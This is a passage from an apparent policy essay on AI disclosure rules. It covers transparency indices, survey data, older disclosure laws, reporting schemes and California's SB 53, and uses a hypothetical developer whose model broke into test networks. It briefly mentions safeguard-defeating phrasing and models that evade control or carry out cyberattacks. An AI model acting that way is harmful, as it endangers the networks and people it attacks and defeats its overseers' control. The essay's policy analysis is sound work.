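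Several of the other requirements correspond to the premise about power, skill and time. Users must receive information while it can still influence a decision. The standards are written for readers who have a reasonable knowledge of business and study the accounts diligently, though FASB accepts that even these readers may sometimes need an adviser. The benefits of reporting information must justify the costs, including the cost to users of analysing it.

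Larkfield's cyberattack test shows how this would work for AI. Under FASB's standard, an uncertain estimate can still be faithful if the company explains how it made the estimate and what might be wrong with it. Larkfield's security team did this when it admitted that it had only nine days for the test. But FASB adds that a faithful estimate may not be particularly useful if it is too uncertain. A regulator might reasonably decide that the result of a nine-day test is too uncertain to support a release and ask for a longer test.

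Accounting standard-setters do not go as far as the strong claim. FASB requires only that information be capable of making a difference in users' decisions, and counts it as relevant even if some users ignore it or already know it. The framework that the AASB adopted also covers stewardship, meaning how well managers have carried out their responsibility for the company's resources. Stewardship is a form of accountability, but the framework also connects it to decisions, since shareholders who dislike what they learn can sell their shares or vote.

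Securities disclosure may also owe much of its success to conditions that don't hold for foundation models. Guha and colleagues report the sceptics' view that it works because shareholders with money at stake can sue over false statements and because analysts turn complicated filings into share prices that anyone can read. Investors can also easily switch to another investment. A patient whose hospital uses Larkfield's model has nothing like a share price to go by and may have no other hospital to go to.

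### Designing AI disclosures around decision points

Guha and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, make the fullest case for applying this reasoning to AI. They examine four popular proposals for regulating it: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They worry about "regulatory misalignment", in which a rule fails to reduce the harm that prompted it or conflicts with another goal. By disclosure they mostly mean information for the public, and they treat reports to the government as registration.

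Research on disclosure in other fields suggests that it works best when people can understand the information, act on it and check it. Fuel efficiency is an example of information people can act on. It matters much more to someone choosing between two family minivans than to someone choosing between a minivan and a two-seat convertible, who will decide based on other differences.

They therefore advise regulators to "identify decision points that AI users face" and design disclosures for them. They discuss two such decisions, which AI system to buy and whether to rely on a particular output, as when a doctor must decide whether to follow a diagnostic program's prediction or order more tests. In both cases, they argue, people need to know how well the system performs and how often it is wrong. Facts about how the developer built it help less, because researchers still do not understand well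 how training data and design affect behaviour. They cite Galactica, which Meta trained on carefully selected scientific publications but which still produced false science much as other models did.

A figure must also be accurate to be useful. People often compare AI disclosures to nutrition labels, but Guha and colleagues point out that American regulators gave up random checks of food long ago. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 1994 that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. A clear label could therefore still mislead a shopper who had a specific choice to make.

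Guha and colleagues make the weak claim that disclosures will be "less impactful", rather than worthless, when recipients cannot use them in a decision. They also list benefits that need no decision point, such as revealing unnoticed harms and informing later policy.

### The public's right to know

Many people reject the premise that the benefit of disclosure comes from what someone then does differently. They believe citizens have a right to know about powerful technology whether or not they act on that knowledge.

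The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) makes this argument. Its two authors had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed that September. Dean Ball is a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo used to work on governance and alignment at OpenAI. They agreed on four measures:

- Developers would tell the public when they first observe a major new capability, as defined in their own safety plans. A government institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
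- Developers would publish the goals and principles that they train their models to follow.
- They would publish their safety cases, meaning their reasons for believing that a model will follow those goals or at least will not cause a catastrophe. They could remove sensitive details.
- The law would protect employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks.

The public and scientists would read the safety cases and could comment on them, but no regulator or other official would have to approve them or make any other decision. Ball and Kokotajlo argue that publishing a model's goals would let users tell intended behaviour from faults and help people notice problems sooner. The most important reason, they say, is that people deserve to know AI's goals "as a matter of basic democratic rights" as it becomes more powerful and spreads through the economy and government.

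Ball and Kokotajlo also warn about concentrated power. Companies could build systems of world-changing ability almost entirely in secret, known only to their own staff and perhaps to senior American officials, an imbalance they consider incompatible with republican government. The value-of-information calculation leaves out this problem. A confidential report to the regulator is worth the full 2.05 whether or not anyone else learns of it, because the calculation assumes that the regulator's losses are the public's losses. Citizens who doubt this have a reason to want the report themselves.

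A defender of the strong claim can answer that citizens do make decisions when they vote, campaign and write to their representatives. Ball and Kokotajlo themselves argue that democratic deliberation about AI is impossible if people have no idea what companies are building. But almost any fact about a foundation model might influence somebody's vote one day. If that is enough to make a decision identifiable, the strong claim excludes almost nothing. A stricter standard would rule out disclosures that many people reasonably regard as a condition of self-government.

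The objection counts much less against the weak claim. Even someone who believes in a right to know has to settle what people most need to know, and thinking about the decisions they face helps. Ball and Kokotajlo did something like this themselves when they proposed that companies disclose that a model has a new capability but keep secret how they achieved it, since the public can debate the capability without knowing the method.

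### Disclosure as a deterrent

People often behave differently when they expect others to see what they do. The American judge Louis Brandeis called electric light "the most efficient policeman", a remark that *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah*, from Asimov's Addendum, applies to AI companies. If he was right, a disclosure rule can change what a company does before anyone reads its report. The premise that disclosure helps only when the recipient can act on it would then be wrong, or at least incomplete.

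The Center for Democracy & Technology argues that a developer rushing to release a model may be tempted to skip an important safety test, but will be more reluctant to do so if it has to admit this publicly. Disclosure seems to have had a similar effect in finance. Guha and colleagues cite research finding that disclosure rules led hedge funds to change how they governed themselves, and that the funds' mandatory reports became more accurate.

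The worked example fixed the chance of danger at 10%, which left out deterrence. Suppose instead that Larkfield, knowing it must publish its results, spends another month on safety and halves the chance to 5%. The expected loss then falls from 10 to 5, even if the regulator has no power to delay the release. The disclosure rule, which seemed worthless before, is therefore worth 5, more than twice what the good test was worth to a regulator with full powers.

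Disclosure deters Larkfield only if the company expects that somebody might react. Customers might leave, employees might resign or a court might hold it liable. But nobody has to specify in advance who will react or how, and if the deterrent works, there may be nothing to react to. The strong claim therefore fails here unless its defenders count the developer's own decision, which would mean giving up the requirement that the recipient be the one who acts.

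The weak claim holds if designers of disclosure rules include developers among the people whose decisions they want to change. Designers who want to stop developers from skipping tests can start from that decision and require a list of the tests skipped. They also have to consider unwelcome changes. Guha and colleagues warn that requiring explanations could push developers towards models that are easier to explain but less accurate. The evidence on whether published information changes behaviour in practice is mixed.

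### Decisions that nobody can foresee

Disclosure can't be designed around a decision that nobody can yet identify, which is a common problem with AI. Ball and Kokotajlo observe that forecasts for the next decade range from a moderate effect, like that of word processing, to something like the arrival of a new and more capable species. No legislature could list the choices it will face across that range.

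Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a way to measure how much people learn from an experiment when the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". He contrasted his method with Blackwell's. Such measures can score trivial information highly, as Washburn's tank example shows, but they do not require anyone to predict future choices.

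Collecting evidence for future laws is a purpose of this kind, and California's working group made it an explicit aim. Guha and colleagues point to the American agency that investigates transport accidents, whose inquiries have led to thousands of safety rules and improvements. Its investigators record why an aircraft crashed before anyone has drafted the rule that the record will eventually support. Disclosure also requires less agreement than other measures, which Guha and colleagues illustrate with police use of facial recognition. Lawmakers must agree that it does more harm than good to ban it, but they can require the police to disclose it if they agree only that the public has an interest in knowing. The disclosure can then provide evidence for a later decision about a ban.

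Waiting to ask for information until a decision comes up works for facts that will still exist then, but not for trends. Someone who wants to know in 2030 how quickly models improved at breaking into networks will need comparable tests from each year leading up to it. FASB similarly notes that some accounts stay useful for years because readers need to identify trends. A law could instead require developers to keep records and disclose them only when a need arises, but those records would not include results from tests that developers never ran.

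This objection refutes the strong claim and limits the weak one. Working back from a decision gives lawmakers little guidance on records meant to inform unknown future choices, so they need another starting point. They might start with the questions on which experts disagree most, or with measurements that could not be reconstructed later. Where the decision to be made is already known, as it is for Larkfield's regulator, the objection does not weaken the case for designing disclosure around it.

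### Unexpected readers

A published document can also reach people its designers never considered. In the worked example, the test that caught only half of dangerous models was useless to the regulator but worth 3.2 to the software firm. A lawmaker who accepted the strong claim and considered only the regulator would have removed that test from the law and left the firm worse off.

Disclosure sometimes attracts unexpected readers whom a law's supporters would not have wanted. Supporters of the US Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records, hoped it would make government more open to the public. According to scholars cited by Guha and colleagues, companies have largely taken it over to spy on one another legally. Financial analysts have used it to better predict healthcare companies' share prices. These users have the power, skill and motive to act on what they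 learn, but their actions do little for the public.

A larger audience therefore increases both the possible benefits and harms of a disclosure. Publishing harmless information, such as a general description of how a developer tests its models, is reasonable because somebody may find a use for it, and the strong claim is wrong to rule this out. Publishing the phrasing that defeats Larkfield's safeguards is different, because an unexpected reader is likely to be an attacker.

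A disclosure designed around one reader's decision usually remains useful to others. Error rates that help a hospital choose a product can also help a journalist compare companies. The weak claim is therefore compatible with publishing for unknown readers, as long as designers do not cut the document down to the single figure their chosen reader needs.

### Who names the decision

If disclosure rules are designed to inform a particular decision, whoever chooses that decision has great influence over what everyone else learns, and a company would prefer a narrow one.

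Accounting shows how this can happen without bad faith. The IFRS Foundation (2011), which oversees the international accounting standards, says the objective of financial reporting focuses on "the information needs of capital providers". That objective leaves out people a company harms unless the harm affects the company's finances.

Listed companies' disclosures about AI have the same focus. American companies use Form 8-K to tell investors about important events, usually within four business days. The Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025) examined 7,856 such filings about AI from 1,741 companies since November 2022. They were almost entirely about commercial matters, such as licensing deals and financial results, and rarely mentioned safety, although the council had not yet analysed their full text. The council proposes adding a category to the form for AI incidents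 that meaningfully affect a company's operations, customers, legal compliance or finances. Companies would then disclose more risks, but the test would still be whether a reasonable investor would want to know about them.

Guha and colleagues are open to the same criticism. Both decisions they single out are made by people who buy or use AI systems, and their conclusion that performance figures are more useful than facts about training data follows largely from that choice. A novelist deciding whether to sue a developer over the use of her books would find facts about training data more useful, because the model's error rate doesn't show what the developer copied.

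Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that every disclosure rule leaves things out. Bommasani and colleagues also chose which 100 items to include in their transparency index, and FASB concedes that general financial reports cannot contain everything every user would find relevant. When lawmakers must state which decision an item serves, other people can see whose needs they considered and object to what is missing. A list with no stated purpose is harder to challenge, because nobody can show that it fails to meet its purpose.

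This reply defends the weak claim, which lets lawmakers add decisions and recipients as people point them out, but not the strong claim. Under the strong claim, anyone whose decision is missing from the official list gets nothing until they persuade the people who wrote it, and they may not know enough to try. Suppose the law named only the regulator's decision about when Larkfield may release its model. The regulator might need to know how many networks the model took over, but not the technical details of the three unfixed flaws the model found in other companies' software. The makers of that software need those details to repair it, but they cannot ask for the appendix that contains them because they do not know it exists.

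## Disclosure to the public

A published document reaches people who face very different decisions. Someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot about her symptoms wants to know how often it gets medical questions wrong and who will see her conversation. A voter needs facts about the whole industry, such as how often models cause serious harm and what governments use them for. A novelist deciding whether to sue a developer needs evidence that it trained its model on her books. Someone deciding whether to report a fault needs somewhere to send the report, and would like to know whether others have had the same problem. Investors deciding whether to buy an AI company's shares mostly want to know its costs, revenues and legal risks, and securities law already requires companies to disclose some of this.

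Many people have only some of these choices. A shopper whose bank's software wrongly blocked her card never chose the model behind it, so test scores for rival models are of little use to her. She can complain, sue, change banks or vote for stricter rules.

Hardly any of these people would read Larkfield's sixty pages. Journalists and campaign groups often read such documents for them, because one specialist can spend a week on a report and summarise the important part in a paragraph for a million people. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, publishes grades for AI companies. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven independent experts graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition. They ranked Anthropic first but criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a possible link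 to a strike on a school in Iran that the Washington Post had reported. A panel like this can weigh news reports as well as company documents, which matters because companies rarely volunteer such information about themselves.

*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a website critical of the company, grades OpenAI against an agreement it signed with California's attorney general in 2025. The agreement gave the nonprofit that controls OpenAI a year to add one director who did not also sit on the board of the business. The nonprofit did so about six weeks before the deadline, which brought the number of such directors to two out of eleven. Outsiders could check this because the published agreement contained a specific promise with a deadline.

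The press and campaigners also notice when a document is missing. Google published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 late, and British lawmakers questioned whether the company had kept its public commitments, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). But the press and campaigners have their own priorities, and may never report a dull fact that would help someone choose a chatbot.

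### How the Index scores developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic count of what developers publish. It has 100 indicators, which appeared earlier as a proposed template for company reports. Each is a yes-or-no question worth one point, such as whether the developer discloses a policy to protect whistleblowers. The researchers score each company on one flagship model.

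Two researchers score every answer independently and discuss any disagreement. They made 1,300 scoring decisions for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and initially agreed on 89.4% of them. Each company then sees its scores and can contest them or publish more information to raise them.

In 2023 the researchers collected the information by searching the internet. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) instead asked companies to write reports answering all 100 questions, and published the reports. In 2025 seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for six others that had not.

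| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow (a joint project), 85 | Adept, 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

The latest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index is from December 2025. Much of the improvement in the 2024 edition came from asking companies for information. They released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which raised the average score by 14.2 points, from about 44. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its first model card for the assessed model during the process. Some companies seem to have withheld information mainly because nobody had asked for it in a form they could answer.

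### The fall in 2025

The averages of 58 and 41 are not directly comparable because both the questions and the companies changed. The drop is still often cited as evidence that AI companies are growing more secretive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, repeats that transparency declined in 2025.

Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were revised, and nine were unchanged. Some were deliberately made harder to meet. For example, companies used to earn a point for almost any description of what their model could do, but now they have to list the abilities they specifically trained it to have.

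Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the Index for the first time and averaged less than 22 points. Five companies from 2024 dropped out, including the makers of that year's top model. The nine companies scored in both years averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of 6 points rather than 17. This smaller fall partly reflects the harder questions. It may also reflect that Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024, while the researchers compiled them in 2025. Reports that the researchers compiled scored about half as much as those that companies wrote, partly because only a company can add facts it has never published.

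Some companies did become less open, since they stopped answering questions that had not changed. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but withheld it in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft as its compute provider. Meta had disclosed both the type and the number of chips it used, but in 2025 it gave only the type. It also published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Bommasani and colleagues. The evidence supports a decline in openness at several large developers, but not a 17-point fall across the industry.

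### What companies leave out

The gaps are easier to interpret than the averages, because companies have scored badly on the same subjects in every edition. In 2025 they earned 15% of the available points for the properties of their training data, 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for compute, and 29% for the models' impact. They earned 69% for their policies on acceptable use. All 13 companies published their terms of use and a log of changes to the model. Companies have other reasons to publish these documents, which protect them in disputes or help their customers.

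Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Companies have a commercial reason to publish good capability scores, which sell products, but risk results could help someone sue them. None of the companies disclosed how far their training data overlapped with the test questions, so a person comparing two chatbots can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers.

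A voter worried about electricity prices or climate change would also learn little, since ten of the companies disclosed nothing about the energy and water used in training or the carbon emitted. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed what their models cost to build, which was about $10 million and $7–8 million respectively. Publishing a model's weights does not fill all of these gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable models with downloadable weights came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

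The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for companies serving both businesses and consumers and 22.5 for the two that serve mainly consumers. The Index suggests that businesses ask harder questions than individuals do because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it. This finding is tentative, since the top group has only four companies and one of them, Amazon, scored 39. If it is right, ordinary users choosing between chatbots put little pressure on developers to disclose anything.

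### Points without a purpose

A score out of 100 doesn't depend on what anyone will do with the information. This was a central complaint in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, Gyges and colleagues, 2023), a response to the index's first edition. It appeared on the blog of EleutherAI, a group that develops open-source AI. Like California's working group, the critics saw transparency as a means to other ends, and they argued that a total means little when disclosures are added up without reference to those ends. They also cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. A rich company could raise its score by hiring staff to write documents that address every indicator and help nobody.

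Lambert and his co-authors also objected that releasing a model's weights and training data, which machine-learning researchers consider the basis of transparency, was worth about three points in a hundred. More than ten questions, such as how the developer handles appeals from banned users, made no sense to them for a research model that nobody sold as a service. They were not neutral, since they had worked on BLOOM-Z, one of the models scored, or belonged to institutions involved in it. They judged that BLOOM-Z deserved 85%.

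The 2025 results show how a total score can mislead someone making a particular decision. Writer scored 72 overall and OpenAI 35. But OpenAI earned 60% of the points on questions about the model's risks, compared with Writer's 40%, and 80% on what the developer had done to reduce those risks, where Writer again earned 40%. A parent who wants to know about a chatbot's dangers before letting a child use it would find more of that information from OpenAI, despite its lower total.

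In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues justified their index by arguing that public debate about AI was muddled and short of data, and that the index would show whether companies were becoming more or less open. In 2024 they added that an index gives companies concrete targets and helps employees who want more disclosure argue for it inside the company. They acknowledged from the start that companies could game the scores. By 2025 they had dropped or tightened indicators that rewarded useless disclosures, conceding part of the critics' case.

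They also pointed to evidence that public measurement can change what companies do. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests showing that face-recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii made far more mistakes on some groups of people than on others. Bommasani and colleagues recount that when Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the tests a year later, those three companies had narrowed the differences considerably. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first tests had left out, had differences about as large as the original three had shown in 2018. Five systems are a small sample, but Amazon and Kairos provide a useful comparison because general progress in the technology would presumably have helped them too. However, the Index measures what companies publish rather than how many errors their systems make, so a company can raise its score without improving its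 model.

It is hard to state a single purpose for an index that has many kinds of readers. Such an index can still report results by subject, as this one does, and readers making a decision should use those results rather than the total.

### Disclosure behind closed doors

The Index gives no credit for information that a company sends confidentially to a regulator or a customer, a limit its researchers acknowledge. A falling score could therefore mean that a company is disclosing less, or disclosing the same things to fewer people.

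Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, academics and campaign groups, reviewed more than 150 papers, websites and reports to see what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) concludes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on disclosure "behind closed doors", and that private disclosure cannot create the trust and accountability that public disclosure does.

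Some laws fit this description. California, for example, requires confidential summaries of risks from internal use, although it also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. The Partnership's claim about the overall trend is hard to test because outsiders cannot count confidential disclosures. Confidential reports are a loss to the public only where they replace something the company could safely have published.

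The Partnership's findings on public information are more encouraging than the Index's. The leading organisations made significant progress between 2025 and 2026 in sharing how people use their models, and the public now has more information than ever before on use and possible effects on jobs. Anthropic, for example, has published an analysis of one million conversations with its models. The two assessments are compatible because the Partnership described the best performers, while the Index's average includes companies that publish almost nothing.

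The Partnership found much less information about harm. Developers report child sexual abuse material that people upload or generate, but nobody outside the companies knows how common other kinds of misuse are. Some developers also report security incidents but often overlook wider harms to users and society. A voter can therefore learn what people use chatbots for, but not how often that use causes serious harm, which she would most need to know to judge whether the law should be stricter.

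### What users say they are missing

People also have to find the information and understand it. Genevieve Smith and three colleagues surveyed 400 people for *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*. They compared end users of generative AI with policymakers and with "builders", who develop AI or put it into products. Of the 13 features they asked about, six were things a user might see while using a product, such as sources for an answer or a statement of how confident the system is. The other seven, such as independent audits and information on training data, concerned how the company runs and oversees the system.

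Respondents rated the importance of each feature from one to five and said whether the AI tool they used had it. To calculate the gap, the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage of respondents who said the feature was available, excluding those who did not know. For example, a feature rated 80 that 50% said was available had a gap of 30.

| | End users | Builders | Policymakers |
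|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 250 | 94 | 56 |
| Average importance of the features (0–100) | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Average share who said a feature was available | 47% | 65% | 60% |
| Said current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Knew of or had used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

The three groups want much the same things, above all accurate answers and protection of their privacy, but they differ in what they think they have. The gap between what they want and what they think they have averaged about 35 points for end users and below 20 for builders. The largest gap for end users, 55 points, was for statements of how confident the system is, which builders and policymakers also found lacking.

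The size of a gap between importance and availability has no clear meaning by itself, because importance is a rating and availability is a percentage of people. Comparing the three groups is more informative, since they rated importance almost equally and the difference must come from availability. But the survey measured what people believed was available, and a company may well have published a privacy policy that a builder knows how to find and an ordinary user does not. Many people did not know whether something was available. For example, 121 of the 400 could not say whether independent audits existed.

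Even specialists miss things that companies have published. When the Index's researchers compiled reports for six companies in 2025, they also had an AI agent search the same material. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had overlooked on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on eight. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts had to check its work. Tools like this could make it much less work for a newspaper or campaign group to read companies' disclosures on the public's behalf.

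Smith and colleagues also tested whether people's priorities depend on what they are doing. Everyone saw a chatbot's answer about the location of the magnetic north pole and chose the three features that would be most useful. Each group then saw a more serious case. End users read an answer about a headache that had lasted four hours, and the share who wanted to know the limits of what the system should be used for rose from 12% to 44%. Builders chose a model for a customer-service product, and the share who picked at least one feature about how the company runs or oversees the system rose from 56% to 77%. Policymakers, who were researching AI rules with a chatbot, showed no such shift. Their case concerned a serious subject, but they only had to judge an answer, as in the first case.

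These results suggest that people want different information for different decisions, which is consistent with the argument for decision-based disclosure. They don't show that the information would improve anyone's decisions. Survey respondents valued a chatbot's statement that it was 96% confident in its answer, but nobody tested whether such a statement would be accurate. A wrong answer about a headache could do more harm with a high confidence percentage than without one.

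The sample was also not representative. Smith and colleagues recruited 290 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and 110 through their own professional networks. All had to speak English, about two-thirds lived in the United States or South Africa, only 12 came from low- and lower-middle-income countries, and few were over 54. Policymakers who know AI researchers may be better informed than most policymakers, which would exaggerate the difference between policymakers and ordinary users. The 28% figure describes these 250 users and may not hold for the public.

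### Restaurant grades and the Toxics Release Inventory

Little is known yet about whether publishing information about AI changes what companies do, but older disclosure laws have decades of results. *Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, compares such laws and describes how they work when they succeed. Readers notice the information and choose differently, and the company notices this and changes what it does. The information has to become part of both sides' routines. For example, diners see a restaurant's hygiene grade on the door as they decide whether to eat there, and the owner already tracks the day's takings.

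Restaurant grades were long a favourite example of public disclosure. Los Angeles County introduced them in 1998, and restaurants displayed an A, B or C in the window after each inspection. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the change in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), using inspection scores, restaurants' revenue and hospital records. Inspection scores rose, and customers began to favour cleaner restaurants. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

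The most important of these results did not hold up. Daniel Ho, who also sits on the Index's advisory board, re-examined it with Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report by law. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before grading began, so illness there would have fallen anyway. The original method showed the same "effect" in other southern counties, which had not changed their grading. The re-examination concerned illness, so customers may still have responded to the grades, but there is no longer good evidence that grading reduced illness.

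Ho had already found problems with the grades themselves in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), which analysed more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A, so the grades did not help diners choose between them. In New York, a restaurant's score at one inspection poorly predicted its score at the next.

An AI grade on a product page could fail in the same ways. A transparency score has the further problem that it is closer to a grade for whether a restaurant published its inspection report than to a grade for its kitchen. The history also shows how easily researchers can credit a disclosure law with an improvement that would have happened without it. If harmful answers from chatbots become rarer after a law takes effect, better training methods could be the reason, so researchers would need to compare developers that the law covers with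 similar ones that it does not.

The US Toxics Release Inventory has a better, though still mixed, record. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report how much they release each year, and the government publishes the figures for each plant. The law doesn't limit the releases. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that the companies on the list lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the first figures came out in 1989. Journalists were more likely to write about the heavier polluters. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose share prices had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

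Reported releases fell by nearly half over the following decade or so, but the companies supplied the numbers. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), de Marchi and Hamilton compared them with readings from government air monitors, which did not always show the large drops that companies had reported. Some plants also reduced their use of a chemical to just below the amount that triggers reporting, so their remaining releases were no longer counted. Bennear (2008) estimated that this could account for as much as 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

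The inventory suggests that public disclosure can work even if most of the public never reads it, since investors and journalists did much of the reading. Its figures were also easier to compare and check than most AI disclosures are. A pound of benzene is the same at every plant and in every year, and an outsider with a monitor can measure it in the air. The closest equivalents for AI are energy use, the number of serious incidents, or the number of accounts a company has banned for misuse. Even these would need common definitions, because the Partnership on AI found that companies report environmental effects in different ways. Falling share prices could not put pressure on every developer, as none of the seven start-ups in the 2025 Index had publicly traded shares at the time. Laws that apply only above a certain amount of training compute may also lead developers to stay just below it,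 as the chemical plants did.

### The case against telling consumers more

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider reject laws that require disclosure to ordinary people facing complicated and unfamiliar choices. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book, they argue that such laws almost always fail. Reading takes time and skill that people don't have, and many would rather not make the decision at all. Each new disclosure also competes with all the others for attention, so a notice that looks reasonable by itself adds to a pile that nobody reads. Lawmakers keep requiring more because disclosure seems cheap and offends few people.

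Evidence from software supports them. For *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of them read very little of it. People choosing a chatbot are unlikely to read a 200-page system card more often, and if Smith's respondents are representative, most have never heard of system cards.

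The objection is much weaker against disclosures that reach the public through other people. The toxic release figures did not require householders to study chemistry, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider themselves observe that people facing a hard choice usually want advice more than data. This favours writing long documents for the journalists, campaigners and researchers who will use them, and putting the few facts that users need into the product. Larkfield could publish its result of seven networks out of twenty, compared with one for the previous model, and describe the method used, so that a reporter can see the change and ask an expert what it means. A patient using the hospital software built on Larkfield's model needs something much shorter, such as an on-screen warning not to use it to diagnose chest pain.

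## Reporting to regulators

Unlike a newspaper reader, a government can respond to a report by holding back Larkfield's model, fining the company, or telling power companies to repair their networks. These decisions require different facts, and some are much more urgent than others.

| Decision | What the government needs to know | When |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Signs that a company broke a rule or hid a danger, and which records would settle the matter | While the records still exist |
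| Delay or block a release | What the model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how far to trust the tests | Before release |
| Fine a company | What the law or the company's own policy required, and proof of what the company did | Before the time limit for a lawsuit |
| Warn people | Who is in danger, from what, and how they can protect themselves | Within hours or days |
| Prepare defences | Which attacks models are making easier, and which systems are exposed | Months ahead, if possible |
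| Write new rules | How often harm occurs across the industry, and which precautions reduce it | Over several years |

Larkfield's result of seven networks out of twenty is relevant to deciding whether to delay the release. It would support a fine only if the law or Larkfield's safety framework set a limit that the model exceeded. The appendix on the three unfixed software flaws is useful for issuing a warning only until attackers find the flaws themselves.

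A reporting law therefore has to direct each fact to an agency that can use it. For example, a test result may be useless to a regulator that cannot delay the release but still help an emergency agency prepare hospitals for an attack.

### Reports shared between developers and government

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme designed around the decisions that recipients have to make. Developers would report safety information to the government and to each other, and each recipient would choose how to respond. If a report showed that a model had new biological abilities, government experts might propose more tests, while a rival developer might revise its safety framework or screen its customers more carefully. Independent experts would see much of the same material and advise both the government and developers.

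Only the government would learn how a developer built its model, including the training data and hardware, and what future models it planned, because competitors could exploit these details. The government, other developers and the experts would receive test results, descriptions of safeguards and accounts of incidents, including near misses, in which a model could have caused harm but did not. The AI Incident Database, which held more than 2,000 reports at the time, covered only harm that had already happened.

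A developer would have to contribute reports to receive any. This would give companies a reason to join and stop them from learning from others' mistakes while hiding their own.

Kolt and colleagues want any government body that receives reports to be able to keep secrets, understand what it reads, act impartially, and have the staff and legal authority to respond. They say governments will have to develop this new combination of abilities. They also suggest sending reports to different agencies according to the type of danger, so that cybersecurity specialists, for example, read about cyberattacks.

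It is hard to decide what rivals may see, because some information serves both safety and competition. A technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably, for example, is a safeguard that also improves the product. The scheme has no precise rule for such cases, only sample lists for cybersecurity and biology. Under the cybersecurity list, Larkfield would share its network tests with rivals and tell only the government where its data centres are. The makers of the three flawed programs are neither frontier developers nor chosen experts, so they would receive nothing directly, and someone in government would have to pass the warning on to them.

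Companies also have reasons not to report. A report could reveal trade secrets, damage their reputation or help someone sue them, and no company wants to be the only one admitting to problems. A duty to disclose test results may even discourage developers from testing thoroughly. Kolt and colleagues propose removing developers' names from some reports before competitors see them, and protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part. Developers could also pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they report in good faith. However, badly drafted liability protection could leave a victim with nobody to sue.

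### California's law, duty by duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, was the first American state law specifically about frontier model safety. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on "large" developers, defined as having annual revenue above $500 million.

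The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control. Suppose Larkfield and its new model are both large enough for the law to apply.

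Larkfield must first publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. Larkfield must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

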